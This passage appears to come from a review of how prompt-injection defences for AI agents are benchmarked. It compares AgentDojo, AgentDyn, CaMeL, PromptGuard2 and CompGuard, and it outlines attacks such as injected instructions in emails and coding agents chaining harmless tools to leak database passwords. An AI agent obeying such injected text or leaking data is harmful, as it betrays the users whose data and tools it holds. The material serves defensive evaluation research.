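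However, harmless tasks can't reveal a weak attack. In *ToolHazard* (2026), the attacker's success rate against GPT-5 ranged from 1.2% to 59.1% across six ways of presenting the malicious instruction. In those two cases, GPT-5 scored 81.1% and 77.1%, respectively, on the user's tasks. An evaluator who tried only the weakest version would have concluded that GPT-5 was nearly immune. The technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a stronger check, in which another language model revises each attack up to six times before the evaluator counts the attack as failed.

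### Harmless tasks that need what the defence removes

A defence can score well on harmless tasks if those tasks never require what it blocks. AgentDojo's tool filter has the agent choose its tools before it reads any outside data. A request to summarise emails needs a tool for reading but not for sending, so an attacker can't make the agent send anything. The filter reduced attack success to 7.5%. Debenedetti and colleagues note that it fails if the agent can't plan its tools in advance, or if the user's task already needs the tools that the attacker wants, as in 17% of their cases.

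Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. Helpful instructions from outside sources are also rare in AgentDojo, so a defence can ignore all such instructions with little effect on how many tasks the agent completes. Each of the 60 tasks in *AgentDyn*, their successor to AgentDojo, requires replanning and includes at least one helpful outside instruction, such as a request to enter a code sent by email. The table shows how GPT-4o performed with some of the defences they tested.

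| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after each step | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| PromptGuard2, which screens outside data | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT, which plans ahead but can adjust | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| ProtectAI, which screens outside data | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
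| CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything from outside. On AgentDojo, its attack success rate was near zero and it performed well on harmless tasks. On AgentDyn, its attack success rate is zero, but it also completes none of the users' tasks. Its AgentDojo score was accurate for tasks that an agent can plan in advance, but was of little use for predicting its performance on other tasks.

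PromptGuard2 shows why the two utility measures have to be separate. It seems harmless when there is no attack, but when it detects one, it discards the whole document or message, including the parts the user needs. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working could exploit this (own reasoning).

Undefended models need the same checks. Without a defence, Llama 3.3 70B has an attack success rate of 11.9%, compared with GPT-4o's 37.8%, but it completes only 10% of the harmless tasks. Li and colleagues also concede that their attacks are relatively weak against the latest models, so a low attack success rate on AgentDyn is less informative than a low score on its harmless tasks.

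### The same tools for harmless and harmful tasks

A defence could also pass by blocking a few dangerous tools if the harmless tasks didn't use them. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, designed their benchmark to rule this out. They study attacks in which a coding agent combines several tools that are harmless on their own. Their 100 harmless developer tasks use the same 32 tools as the attacks. For example, a tool that posts test results to a team's chat in a harmless task sends out database passwords in an attack. Blocking that tool would stop the attack but also make the harmless task fail.

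The paper's own defence, CompGuard, tracks where data came from and limits what each tool can access. On 280 core attack tasks, an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 79.6% without CompGuard and an average of 0.8% with it. The share of harmless tasks completed rose from 91% to 98%. An earlier, cruder version treated a whole file as secret if any part of it was secret. The matched harmless tasks helped to distinguish the two versions, because the earlier one raised false alarms on 10% of them and the final one on 2%.

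On harmless tasks, all nine failures without CompGuard were runs that reached the 50-step limit. CompGuard prevented these failures by cutting off unproductive detours. A higher limit might remove much of its advantage (own reasoning).

The undefended runs again show which zero success rates are informative. Six of the eight types of attack succeeded in at least 94% of undefended runs. The type that opens a hidden channel for sending data out succeeded in only two of 35. CompGuard reduced this to zero, but that result is less informative because the attack almost always failed without it.

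Matching the tools can still leave other differences between the harmless tasks and the attacks. CompGuard requires a person's approval before an agent changes certain sensitive files, such as those that control automatic builds. None of the harmless tasks triggered an approval request, although two of the eight types of attack target these files. The benchmark therefore can't measure how much CompGuard would slow down a developer with a legitimate reason to edit them. Adding harmless tasks that change the same files would test this (own reasoning). Shah and Kathrotia built both the benchmark and the defence, so a test by another team would be stronger evidence.
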